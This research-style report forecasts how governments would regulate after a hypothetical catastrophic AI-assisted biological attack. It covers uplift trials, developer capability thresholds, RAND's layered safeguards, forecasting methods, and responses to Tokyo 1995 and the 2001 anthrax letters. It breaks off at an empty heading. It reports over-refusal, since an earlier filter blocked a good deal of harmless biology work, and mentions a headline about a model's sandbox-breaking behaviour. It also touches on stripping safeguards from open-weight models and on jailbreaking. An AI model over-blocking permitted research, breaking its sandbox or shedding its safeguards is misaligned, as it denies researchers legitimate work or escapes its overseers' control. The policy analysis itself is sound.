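# Forecasting how governments would regulate after a catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack

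## AI-assisted biological attacks and the points where rules could act

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) or a toxin to harm people. An AI-assisted biological attack is one in which an AI system materially helped the attacker, for instance by supplying knowledge or designs the attacker could not have obtained alone. As of November 2026, no catastrophic attack of this kind is publicly known. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that bioterrorism of any sort has been very rare.

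AI companies have so far reported less serious incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed that its systems had refused to help write a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines.

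Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that moves a problem up the political agenda. A catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack would surely be one. Such an event creates pressure to act but doesn't determine what governments do, and officials in a hurry mostly choose measures that somebody has already worked out. Those measures depend largely on the steps an attacker has to complete.

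### The stages of an attack

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, argues in the institute's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting an answer from a chatbot is a small part of a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and would face technical, operational and motivational barriers at every stage. Regulators could therefore act on information, materials, laboratory work or release.

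At the information stage, regulation would target the AI model or the firm behind it, and its effect would depend heavily on how the firm distributes the model. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut people off, and a government can order it to do any of these things or to suspend the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can download, change and run it, nobody can recall it, and Guerra's team found that stripping out the safeguards was trivial and cheap. To do more than slow the spread of such a model, a rule has to apply before publication.

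The AI models at issue include biological design tools as well as chatbots. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites analysts who counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. They looked closely at 57 leading tools, and 61.5% of the ones they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A law aimed at a handful of large AI companies would miss most of these tools.

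The strictest instrument at this stage is licensing, a rule that nobody may train, release or sell a model without prior government approval. Managed access is milder. The tool stays available, but only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Anthropic already runs a version of this voluntarily. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and a different model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked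 about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. If that is right, the earlier filter was blocking a good deal of harmless work.

A government can also regulate compute, the hardware and processing time needed to train or run an AI model. Much of it sits in data centres whose owners rent it out. Customer checks for cloud services would require those owners to verify who their customers are. The checks would cover someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines, but not someone who runs a smaller one at home.

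At the materials stage, the attacker has to obtain physical materials from someone. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the maker ships anything. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a critical control point because it is where a digital sequence, whatever designed it, becomes a physical molecule. A government under pressure can therefore tighten screening without knowing which AI model the attacker used. Some firms screen voluntarily, and a mandatory rule would require the rest to do so.

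Rules have the least effect on laboratory work, at least when the attacker is an amateur. Governments license and inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but someone working in secret won't apply for a license. The public is protected mostly by the difficulty of the work, which requires tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people learn at the bench and struggle to get from text. Stopping a release falls to the police and intelligence services. After a release, the remaining measures are detecting the outbreak early, tracing who caused it and distributing treatments. RAND's researchers count even these measures as prevention, reasoning that an attacker who expects a fast response and a quick arrest has less reason to try.

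Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has turned a sequence like this into a small model. It covers only lone attackers or very small groups who engineer a virus, so it leaves out states and non-viral agents such as anthrax. He estimates how many people have the relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would get past the authorities, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. He multiplies these estimates to get expected deaths. Halving any one factor halves expected deaths if the others stay the same, though an attacker who finds one route closed may try another.

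His central estimate is that such an attack causes an epidemic with a probability of 0.15% a year at baseline. This rises to 1.0% if nobody adds new safeguards and AI both helps to produce workable attack plans and raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. The 90% range around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%, so that figure is only a rough guide. Six subject experts and five practised forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, of 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario.

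### How much AI helps

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with the internet alone. The evidence on it differs rather sharply between computer work and laboratory work.

Early studies found that language models gave little help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024. An OpenAI experiment with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. A red-team exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a language model found no significant difference. Later tests on computer-based tasks found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on biosecurity-relevant problems for up to 13 hours, some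 with several AI models and some with only the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate and beat the expert baseline on several of the tests.

The best evidence on how AI affects laboratory work by novices is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, participants had eight weeks to attempt a series of procedures that together stand in for the practical work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

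Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). There were weak signs that AI helped with smaller parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly so, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

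This trial is a useful corrective to the benchmark scores, but it could not quite settle how much the models of 2025 helped, and it does not settle the question for those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished in either group that, by their own later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion rate in the internet group was 6.6%, and at the top of the confidence interval for the main outcome, AI could have raised it to about 17%. That gain of roughly ten percentage points is the size of Righetti's mark, though that mark is for a harder task. The trial is therefore weak reassurance, because it cannot rule out the effect people are worried about.

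Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 arriving only partway through, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, according to which researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange, so even those who finished were a long way from being able to carry out an attack.

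Biological design tools raise a separate worry, that people could make new agents and not only that more people could make existing ones. Researchers have used such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with experimental confirmation. In August, Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had luckily not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds". The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former American policymakers, sounds more alarmed. According to Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission holds that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering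 a pathogen.

### The developers' own thresholds

Some AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and report, in a document called a system card, whether each new model has reached them. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could substitute for the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon.

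In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also wrote in the model's card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and in November it did not treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached CB-2 either.

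The blogger thezvi offers a sympathetic criticism of that November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had teams work with the model on demanding scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that these results fall short of CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has never said what score would have been enough, and he doubts that the method would detect when a model does reach that threshold.

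A law that made licensing depend on a threshold like CB-2 would need a tighter definition than Anthropic's, and probably someone other than the developer to do the measuring. Developers are also in an awkward position, because after an attack involving one of these models, investigators would have the developer's own published statement that the model, without safeguards, could help a person with modest training make a known weapon.

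### RAND's nine safeguards

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026, lead author Guerra) gives the fullest recent list of things a government might do. It proposes nine barriers. "Defence in depth" means stacking several imperfect barriers so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. The list below groups the nine by purpose and gives the most natural government action for each group.

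| Purpose | Safeguards | Stage | Likely government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Information | Licensing, conditions on release, compulsory vetting of users |
| Restrict access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Materials | Mandatory synthesis screening |
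| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Information and materials | Reporting duties, legal cover for sharing data |
| Deter attackers | Three: early warning, attribution, rapid outbreak response | Release and after | Mostly public spending |

Much of this falls outside ordinary regulation. The three deterrence measures need money and laboratories more than new duties on companies, and a government could fund them without regulating AI firms. Sharing warning signs needs a public body as an intermediary. A person who asks one AI company slightly odd questions and places a slightly odd order with a DNA maker may look harmless to each, and only someone who sees both the questions and the order can notice the pattern. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*,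 which reprints RAND's summary, adds that no single entity can provide the infrastructure for this.

Which safeguards matter most depends on who the attacker is. Cutting off information and materials may stop a person with few resources. A state weapons programme can evade those limits, and RAND's researchers think only the prospect of detection and retaliation is likely to deter it. The list was also drawn up with an extreme case in mind. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), the host describes the report's focus as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. A government facing a smaller attack, with an agent that does not spread from person to person, would benefit less from some of these measures. Scientists would also warn it that restrictions could hinder research, since much biological data is open so that people can use it to find cures. Guerra proposes tiered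 access, which would still let legitimate researchers use the most sensitive data.

RAND also found that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Licensing and screening laws are likely examples. An American licensing law does not stop a developer in China from publishing an open-weight model, and an American screening law does not bind a DNA maker on another continent. Outbreak detection and stocks of treatments remain more effective, because they protect the country that pays for them whatever other countries do.

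Timing further limits a government's options. RAND warns that some of the safeguards will take years to build, test and implement. In the first weeks after an attack, a government could order a developer to take a closed model offline or tell DNA makers to hold certain orders. It could not build a monitoring system spanning dozens of companies and several countries that quickly unless someone had started on it beforehand.

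## Defining the attack and the question to be forecast

A forecast of how governments would respond needs a date, because a government could order one model offline within days but would need years to set up a monitoring system. It must also specify the kind of attack, which affects the response. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news outlet, leaves both open. It warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, which "could include" direct rules on safety filters, compulsory data collection, export controls and limits on distributing models. These measures are all plausible, but no later event could prove the warning wrong.

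Even a question that looks precise can go wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

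On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive didn't count towards the forecast, though most people would call it a government restriction on an AI model, because the question covered only initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. Anyone who had read "50% by 2030" as the odds of a government restricting an AI model would have been badly wrong within the week. The panellists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate deployment and use rather than publication, and the directive gives that argument some support.

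### What about the attack changes the answer

"Catastrophic" can mean very different death tolls. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a recent study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that his group counts an event as major above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or above $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from frontier AI laws, so an attack far short of a catastrophe might already trigger a developer's legal duties. FRI's panel also used 50 deaths, but its alternative threshold was $100 billion in damage. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of 10% of everyone alive, or more than 800 million people.

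A forecast for events of one size is of little use for events of another size. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would pass the 50-death or $100 billion mark by the end of 2050. However, the panellists mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and they ranked deliberate weaponization by people lower, so the 62% does not indicate how likely a biological attack is.

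Whether the agent is contagious matters about as much to the forecast as the number of deaths. If it does not spread between people, most of the harm is over by the time officials understand it, and they can turn early to how the attack happened. A contagious agent would keep health ministries and legislatures busy with the outbreak for months and draw in countries with no connection to the attacker. In that case, AI rules would probably come later and amid much greater anger.

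Officials would also want to know whether a state was responsible, and they might form a view before they had evidence. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, senior members of the Bush administration were preoccupied with state sponsors of terrorism in 2001, and some pushed for attacks on countries such as Iraq immediately after 11 September. The anthrax letters that followed killed five people and greatly influenced the president's war cabinet, although investigators took years to attribute them. If officials suspect a state, much of the response moves to sanctions and military threats, and rules for AI companies may become a side issue. A state could realistically get help from AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus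 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

If the attacker used a closed model, a government can give orders to the company that runs it, but if he used an open-weight model, the government can act only against the sites that host copies, the firms that rent out computing, and users. Casper says that open models stay about six months behind closed ones fairly reliably, so suspending a closed model might keep a capability out of reach for only about that long. He also says that people have already posted about 15,000 "uncensored" models, which should no longer refuse harmful requests, on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

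The developer's nationality determines which powers apply. The US government can demand records from an American firm and order it to act. Against a Chinese developer, it can ban use of the model at home and put pressure on hosts, but beyond that it has to rely on diplomacy. Nationality also affects the domestic debate. A Breaking Defense contributor worries that new rules would hold back American AI to China's benefit. That is a reason for leniency if the model was American, but if it was Chinese, the same worry would probably lead politicians to restrict Chinese models and spare domestic ones.

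The forecast also depends on the kind of AI used. The companies behind the leading chatbots are well known, but a biological design tool may come from a university group that keeps no record of its users. After an attack with such a tool, politicians would have more reason to turn to synthesis screening than to licensing.

The feature people most easily overlook is how soon the public accepts that AI played a part. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed at least a dozen people. According to a Tech Against Terrorism report described in The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the plotters' "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. Casper, citing what seems to be the same attack, told Harvard Gazette that models were consulted about chemical compounds like ricin, a poison. Nearly a year later, two informed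 accounts differed on what the AI had been used for, and it is also unclear how much it mattered compared with YouTube.

Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 cases in which AI may have assisted terrorists, with more than 70 deaths in total. None was on a catastrophic scale. AI's contribution may also be spread over many small tasks, some of which look harmless in isolation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using AI to study failed attacks and improve their security, among other things.

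The "material help" that makes an attack AI-assisted therefore needs a threshold. The natural one is whether the AI helped more than an ordinary web search would have, which is the standard Tech Against Terrorism uses in its own tests of AI models. A developer's lawyers would publicly dispute whether the AI's help met that threshold, and until the dispute was settled a government would have a weak case for suspending anything.

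### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which the Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School published on 15 October 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to predict what the first large attack will look like. Casper wrote it with Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich. A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people suppose something has already gone wrong and work out why. Casper and his colleagues asked how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur and two hypothetical scenarios that illustrate such an attack.

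Casper thinks the attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. In his view, developers of closed models can make them very secure, though not perfectly so, if they use refusals and monitoring and also leave dangerous material out of the training data.

This prediction narrows the possibilities less than it may appear to, because after an attack people would call almost any closed model that had helped poorly safeguarded. It is still useful because it suggests who would be blamed. If the attacker got past weak safeguards on a closed model, people could blame the firm for not doing better, and its competitors could say that their own safeguards were stronger. If the attacker used an open-weight model, people would blame the decision to publish it, and perhaps the sites that distributed it, which would implicate every developer of open models. A government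 that had known of the danger and done nothing would prefer either explanation to being blamed itself.

Casper is less confident about biology than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research and there have been no major incidents. He says credible risks exist "within months, or a year or two, if not now". That range is too wide to help with timing, and it also covers cyber and chemical attacks. The pre-mortem doesn't forecast what governments would do after an attack, though Casper hopes it will speed up a better-informed discussion then, so their response needs a separate forecast.

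### The contained case and the pandemic case

Nobody can forecast for every combination of these features. Two reference cases, set far apart, cover much of the range.

| Feature | The contained case | The pandemic case |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Thousands, in the United States | Millions, worldwide |
| Spread between people | None | Contagious |
| Attacker | A small non-state group, identified within weeks | Unknown for months; governments dispute whether a state, a group or an accident was responsible |
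| Model | Closed | Open-weight |
| Developer | American | Chinese |
| Kind of AI | General-purpose chatbot | General-purpose chatbot |
| AI's role | Accepted within weeks, because the developer has records of the attacker's account | Disputed for months along with the origin, because no company has records |

In the contained case, investigators can identify the culprit and the AI company, and they have the chat logs. They establish the facts while the public is still paying attention, and the American government has legal power over nearly everyone involved. Fast action is therefore easier in this case, and the smaller death toll may not weaken the response much.

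In the pandemic case, the harm would be far greater, and everyone would be much less able to respond in proportion to it. By the time investigators could show, perhaps with evidence from an attacker's computer, that an AI model had helped, copies of the model would be everywhere. China would have reason to deny the finding, and other governments would have reason to doubt it. Meanwhile, each country would be passing emergency laws about the disease.

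The cases are conditions for a forecast, not predictions. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticised policymakers for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, a habit that treats what is possible as if it were probable. Detail makes this worse, because each added detail makes a story seem more likely even though it lowers the story's probability. If attacks had seven independent features, each with two equally likely values, any exact combination would occur in one of every 128 attacks on average.

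The two cases also differ in almost every feature. A forecaster who expects a ban in the contained case but not in the pandemic case cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the closed model, the quick identification or the lack of contagion explains the difference. To find out, the forecaster can change one feature and forecast again. The most useful variants are a contained case with an open-weight model and a pandemic case with a closed American one.

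### Four grades of response and three windows

"Governments acted" can describe a press conference or a prison sentence. It helps to separate four grades.

| Grade | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A government states publicly that it will act, or signs a voluntary agreement with firms | One legislator's bill; an anonymous briefing |
| Binding order | The executive uses powers it already has to compel a firm or a class of firms | A request that firms choose to accept |
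| Statute | A legislature passes a new law and it completes every step needed to become law | A bill that has passed one chamber |
| Enforced rule | An authority applies the requirement to an actual firm by inspecting it, refusing a licence, blocking a product or imposing a fine | A law whose duties have not yet started |

Governments do not have to take these steps in order. The June directive was a binding order that needed no new statute. The European Union passed a statute first, adopting its AI Act in 2024, but the Article 93 powers that some of FRI's panellists saw as the earliest plausible trigger for a restriction were due to take effect only in August 2026. A statute can also be weaker than an order if it depends on rules that an agency never finishes writing.

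The forecast windows are 30 days, one year and three years. Within 30 days, a government can make announcements and issue orders under existing powers, but it can pass a statute only in an unusual rush. Within a year, a legislature can pass a law if it had a draft ready. Within three years, an agency can write detailed rules and start applying them, but voters can also remove the legislators who passed the law, or firms can persuade a later legislature to soften it.

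Each window opens on the day a government first publicly confirms the outbreak or poisoning. Opening it when investigators confirm AI's role would hide the delay before that confirmation, which is part of what needs forecasting. In the pandemic case, the first window would probably close before anyone had established that AI was involved, so a forecaster should expect few binding orders on AI in the first month, whatever the death toll.

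### A vague question and its repair

Take the question most people would start with: "Will governments crack down on AI after a biological attack?" Here is a version that somebody could actually score:

> Suppose the contained case occurs. Within 30 days of the first official confirmation, will the US federal government issue a legally binding order that compels the developer of at least one general-purpose AI model to suspend access for all users in the United States?

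The answer is yes if the government publishes such an order or the developer confirms receiving one, even if a court blocks it the next day. An order that cuts off only foreigners, as in June, does not count, and neither does a voluntary withdrawal. The rule on voluntary withdrawal matters most, because a developer whose model had just helped to kill thousands of people would have strong reasons to take it offline before being ordered to, and the government might then never issue an order. The right forecast could therefore be fairly low even if the model were almost certain to go offline within the month. Forecasting whether the model stays available requires a second question. In June, FRI's panellists who expected late restrictions made a similar point, arguing that voluntary restraint by companies substitutes for state action.

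Public forecasting sites set exact deadlines but are less precise about other terms. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include whether human bioengineering will cause a "biological event of high consequence" before 1 January 2030, and a late 2025 copy of the page gives a consensus of 7%. That question covers accidents, and epidemics among animals and plants as well as people. Another concerns whether the federal government would enact a law that "substantively regulates" AI, or authorises such regulation, before 1 January 2026. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "substantively". *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to judge the outcome when no source settles it. Such a council would be useful for a condition like "AI's role is publicly accepted", which no official source will announce. But forecasters would be partly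 predicting the council's opinions, so it should say in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

### Conditional forecasts: the Forecasting Research Institute's study

A forecast of what governments would do after an attack is conditional, because it estimates the probability of a response assuming that the attack has happened. The best model for such questions in this field is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study that recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

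Participants first estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 hypothetical findings about what language models could do, assuming the tests took place in early 2026. Lastly, they supposed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and estimated the risk with and without safeguards.

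| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row combine three measures: frontier models would have to be closed, their developers would protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and major economies would make synthesis screening mandatory. By the median expert's estimates, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That is encouraging, but it rests on judgment alone. Requiring frontier models to be closed is also a far larger step than the other two measures.

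The study's structure carries over to government action if the attack becomes the condition and the safeguards become the outcome. Three of its practices are worth copying: estimating a baseline before adding any condition, using conditions that a third party could verify, and changing one thing at a time. For screening, the baseline would be the chance that Congress makes it mandatory within three years without an attack. Without that number, a forecaster could easily attribute to the attack a law that would have passed anyway.

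Later results show why conditional answers need caution. Most participants had thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' conditional estimate then implied a risk of about 1.5%.

A later FRI survey suggests that the predicted fivefold increase in estimated risk did not happen when the hypothetical came true. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial reported its results. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The comparison is inexact because the participants were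 a different panel and the outbreak question was slightly broader, with $1 trillion in damage also qualifying.

These forecasters also overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory with AI. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, and 5.2% did. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%. A good forecasting record may therefore help more than knowledge of the subject, though Parry and colleagues call the comparison noisy. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Nine raised their estimate of outbreak risk, 26 lowered it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat of the study in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%.

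Forecasts about governments are open to the same error. Someone who imagines thousands of deaths is likely to overestimate the chance that Congress would license AI models, because the deaths are easier to picture than the committee hearings, lawsuits and lobbying. The forecasts in the FRI surveys could at least be checked against a laboratory trial. For government action, the nearest equivalent is the record of what legislatures and agencies did after earlier attacks and epidemics.

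## What governments did after earlier attacks and epidemics

Deliberate attacks with pathogens or poisons are rare, and few have killed more than a handful of people. A forecaster therefore has perhaps eight usable cases, some only loosely similar to an AI-assisted attack. The most informative are the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and COVID-19. After each, a government eventually restricted access to dangerous agents, or research on them, which is the closest counterpart to restricting AI models or DNA orders.

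### How a disaster turns into a law

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists in health and transport for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to learn why some ideas suddenly become law after years without progress. He described three largely independent processes: people notice problems, specialists draft and argue over solutions, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. When the three line up, a "policy window" opens, and somebody with a finished proposal attaches it to the current problem, so the solution is usually older than the problem. The window soon closes, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

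In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn which events open windows for policy change. He counts an event as "focusing" only if it is sudden, uncommon and harmful, its harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. Even then, he found, its effect on policy depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Congress had argued over oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The president signed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, over the objections of a powerful industry.

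The contained case meets all of Birkland's conditions. In the pandemic case, only the disease meets them, so the first opportunity for policy change would be in health, and people who wanted AI rules would have to create another.

Biodefence specialists have a gloomier model, the cycle of "panic and neglect". The former senators Tom Daschle and Joe Lieberman describe it in the foreword to FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2023). In their account, governments spend heavily during a crisis and legislatures often change the law, though too often only incrementally. Then public attention shifts, commitment wanes and governments postpone larger reforms. Daschle was himself sent one of the anthrax letters. The report's sponsor, Emergent BioSolutions, sells an anthrax vaccine and so has an interest in the conclusion that governments spend too little between crises.

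### Tokyo, 1995

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. At least 13 people died and thousands needed treatment. The attack was chemical rather than biological, but the sect had also tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin.

Japan enacted two laws within about a month of the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The first, dated 5 April, banned chemical weapons and required permits to make certain chemicals. Officials had already prepared it so that Japan could join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the country had signed in 1993. The second, dated 21 April, was a short new law that made it a crime to make, possess or release sarin and similar substances. Both remain in force.

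The same sect had used sarin nine months earlier in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Japan passed no law in response. The attack had fewer victims than the one in Tokyo and happened far from the capital, and police wrongly suspected a local resident whose own wife was among the worst injured.

The United States acted more slowly, and the Tokyo attack was only one of its reasons for acting. A month after the subway attack, a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. In May, an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress responded to these events with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed on 24 April 1996, 401 days after the Tokyo attack. Most of the act concerns terrorism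 offences and prisoners' appeals, but Section 511 required the health secretary to list dangerous pathogens and regulate their transfer.

The resulting rule took effect on 15 April 1997, more than two years after the attack. Laboratories had to register before they shipped or received a listed agent, but a laboratory that already held one and never moved it did not have to report it. The rule fitted the Harris case much better than the Aum Shinrikyo attack, which it would not have hindered because the group made its own sarin in Japan.

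### The anthrax letters, 2001

On 4 October 2001, officials confirmed that a man in Florida had inhaled anthrax. Letters containing the bacteria, sent to news organisations and two senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Patriot Act became law on 26 October, 22 days after the Florida case was confirmed. It was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had sought many of the act's powers for years and sent Congress a draft within about a week of those attacks. Section 817 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification and barred some groups, including convicted felons, from possessing listed pathogens.

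Congress voted more than $2 billion for bioterrorism preparedness in December 2001. The law that changed the most for laboratories, the Bioterrorism Act, was signed on 12 June 2002, 251 days after the first confirmed anthrax case. It closed the gap left in 1996 by requiring anyone holding a listed agent to register and staff with access to undergo a federal security check. The main rules began to apply in February 2003, and the system still operates. Little changed internationally, since talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention had failed earlier in 2001 and the anthrax letters did not revive them.

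Congress did all of this without knowing who had sent the letters. In August 2002 the attorney general called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest", and the government later settled his lawsuit for a package worth $5.8 million. Prosecutors did not publicly name Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, until 6 August 2008, a week after he killed himself. No court tested the evidence, and a panel of the National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

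Prosecutors accused Ivins almost seven years after the attack, whereas the main statute took eight months. Legislators evidently can act without a culprit, but they need a theory of what went wrong. In 2002 the theory was that too many people could get hold of pathogens without anybody knowing. If prosecutors were right about Ivins, he was an insider with authorised access, and registration would have done little to stop him.

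### COVID-19 and risky research

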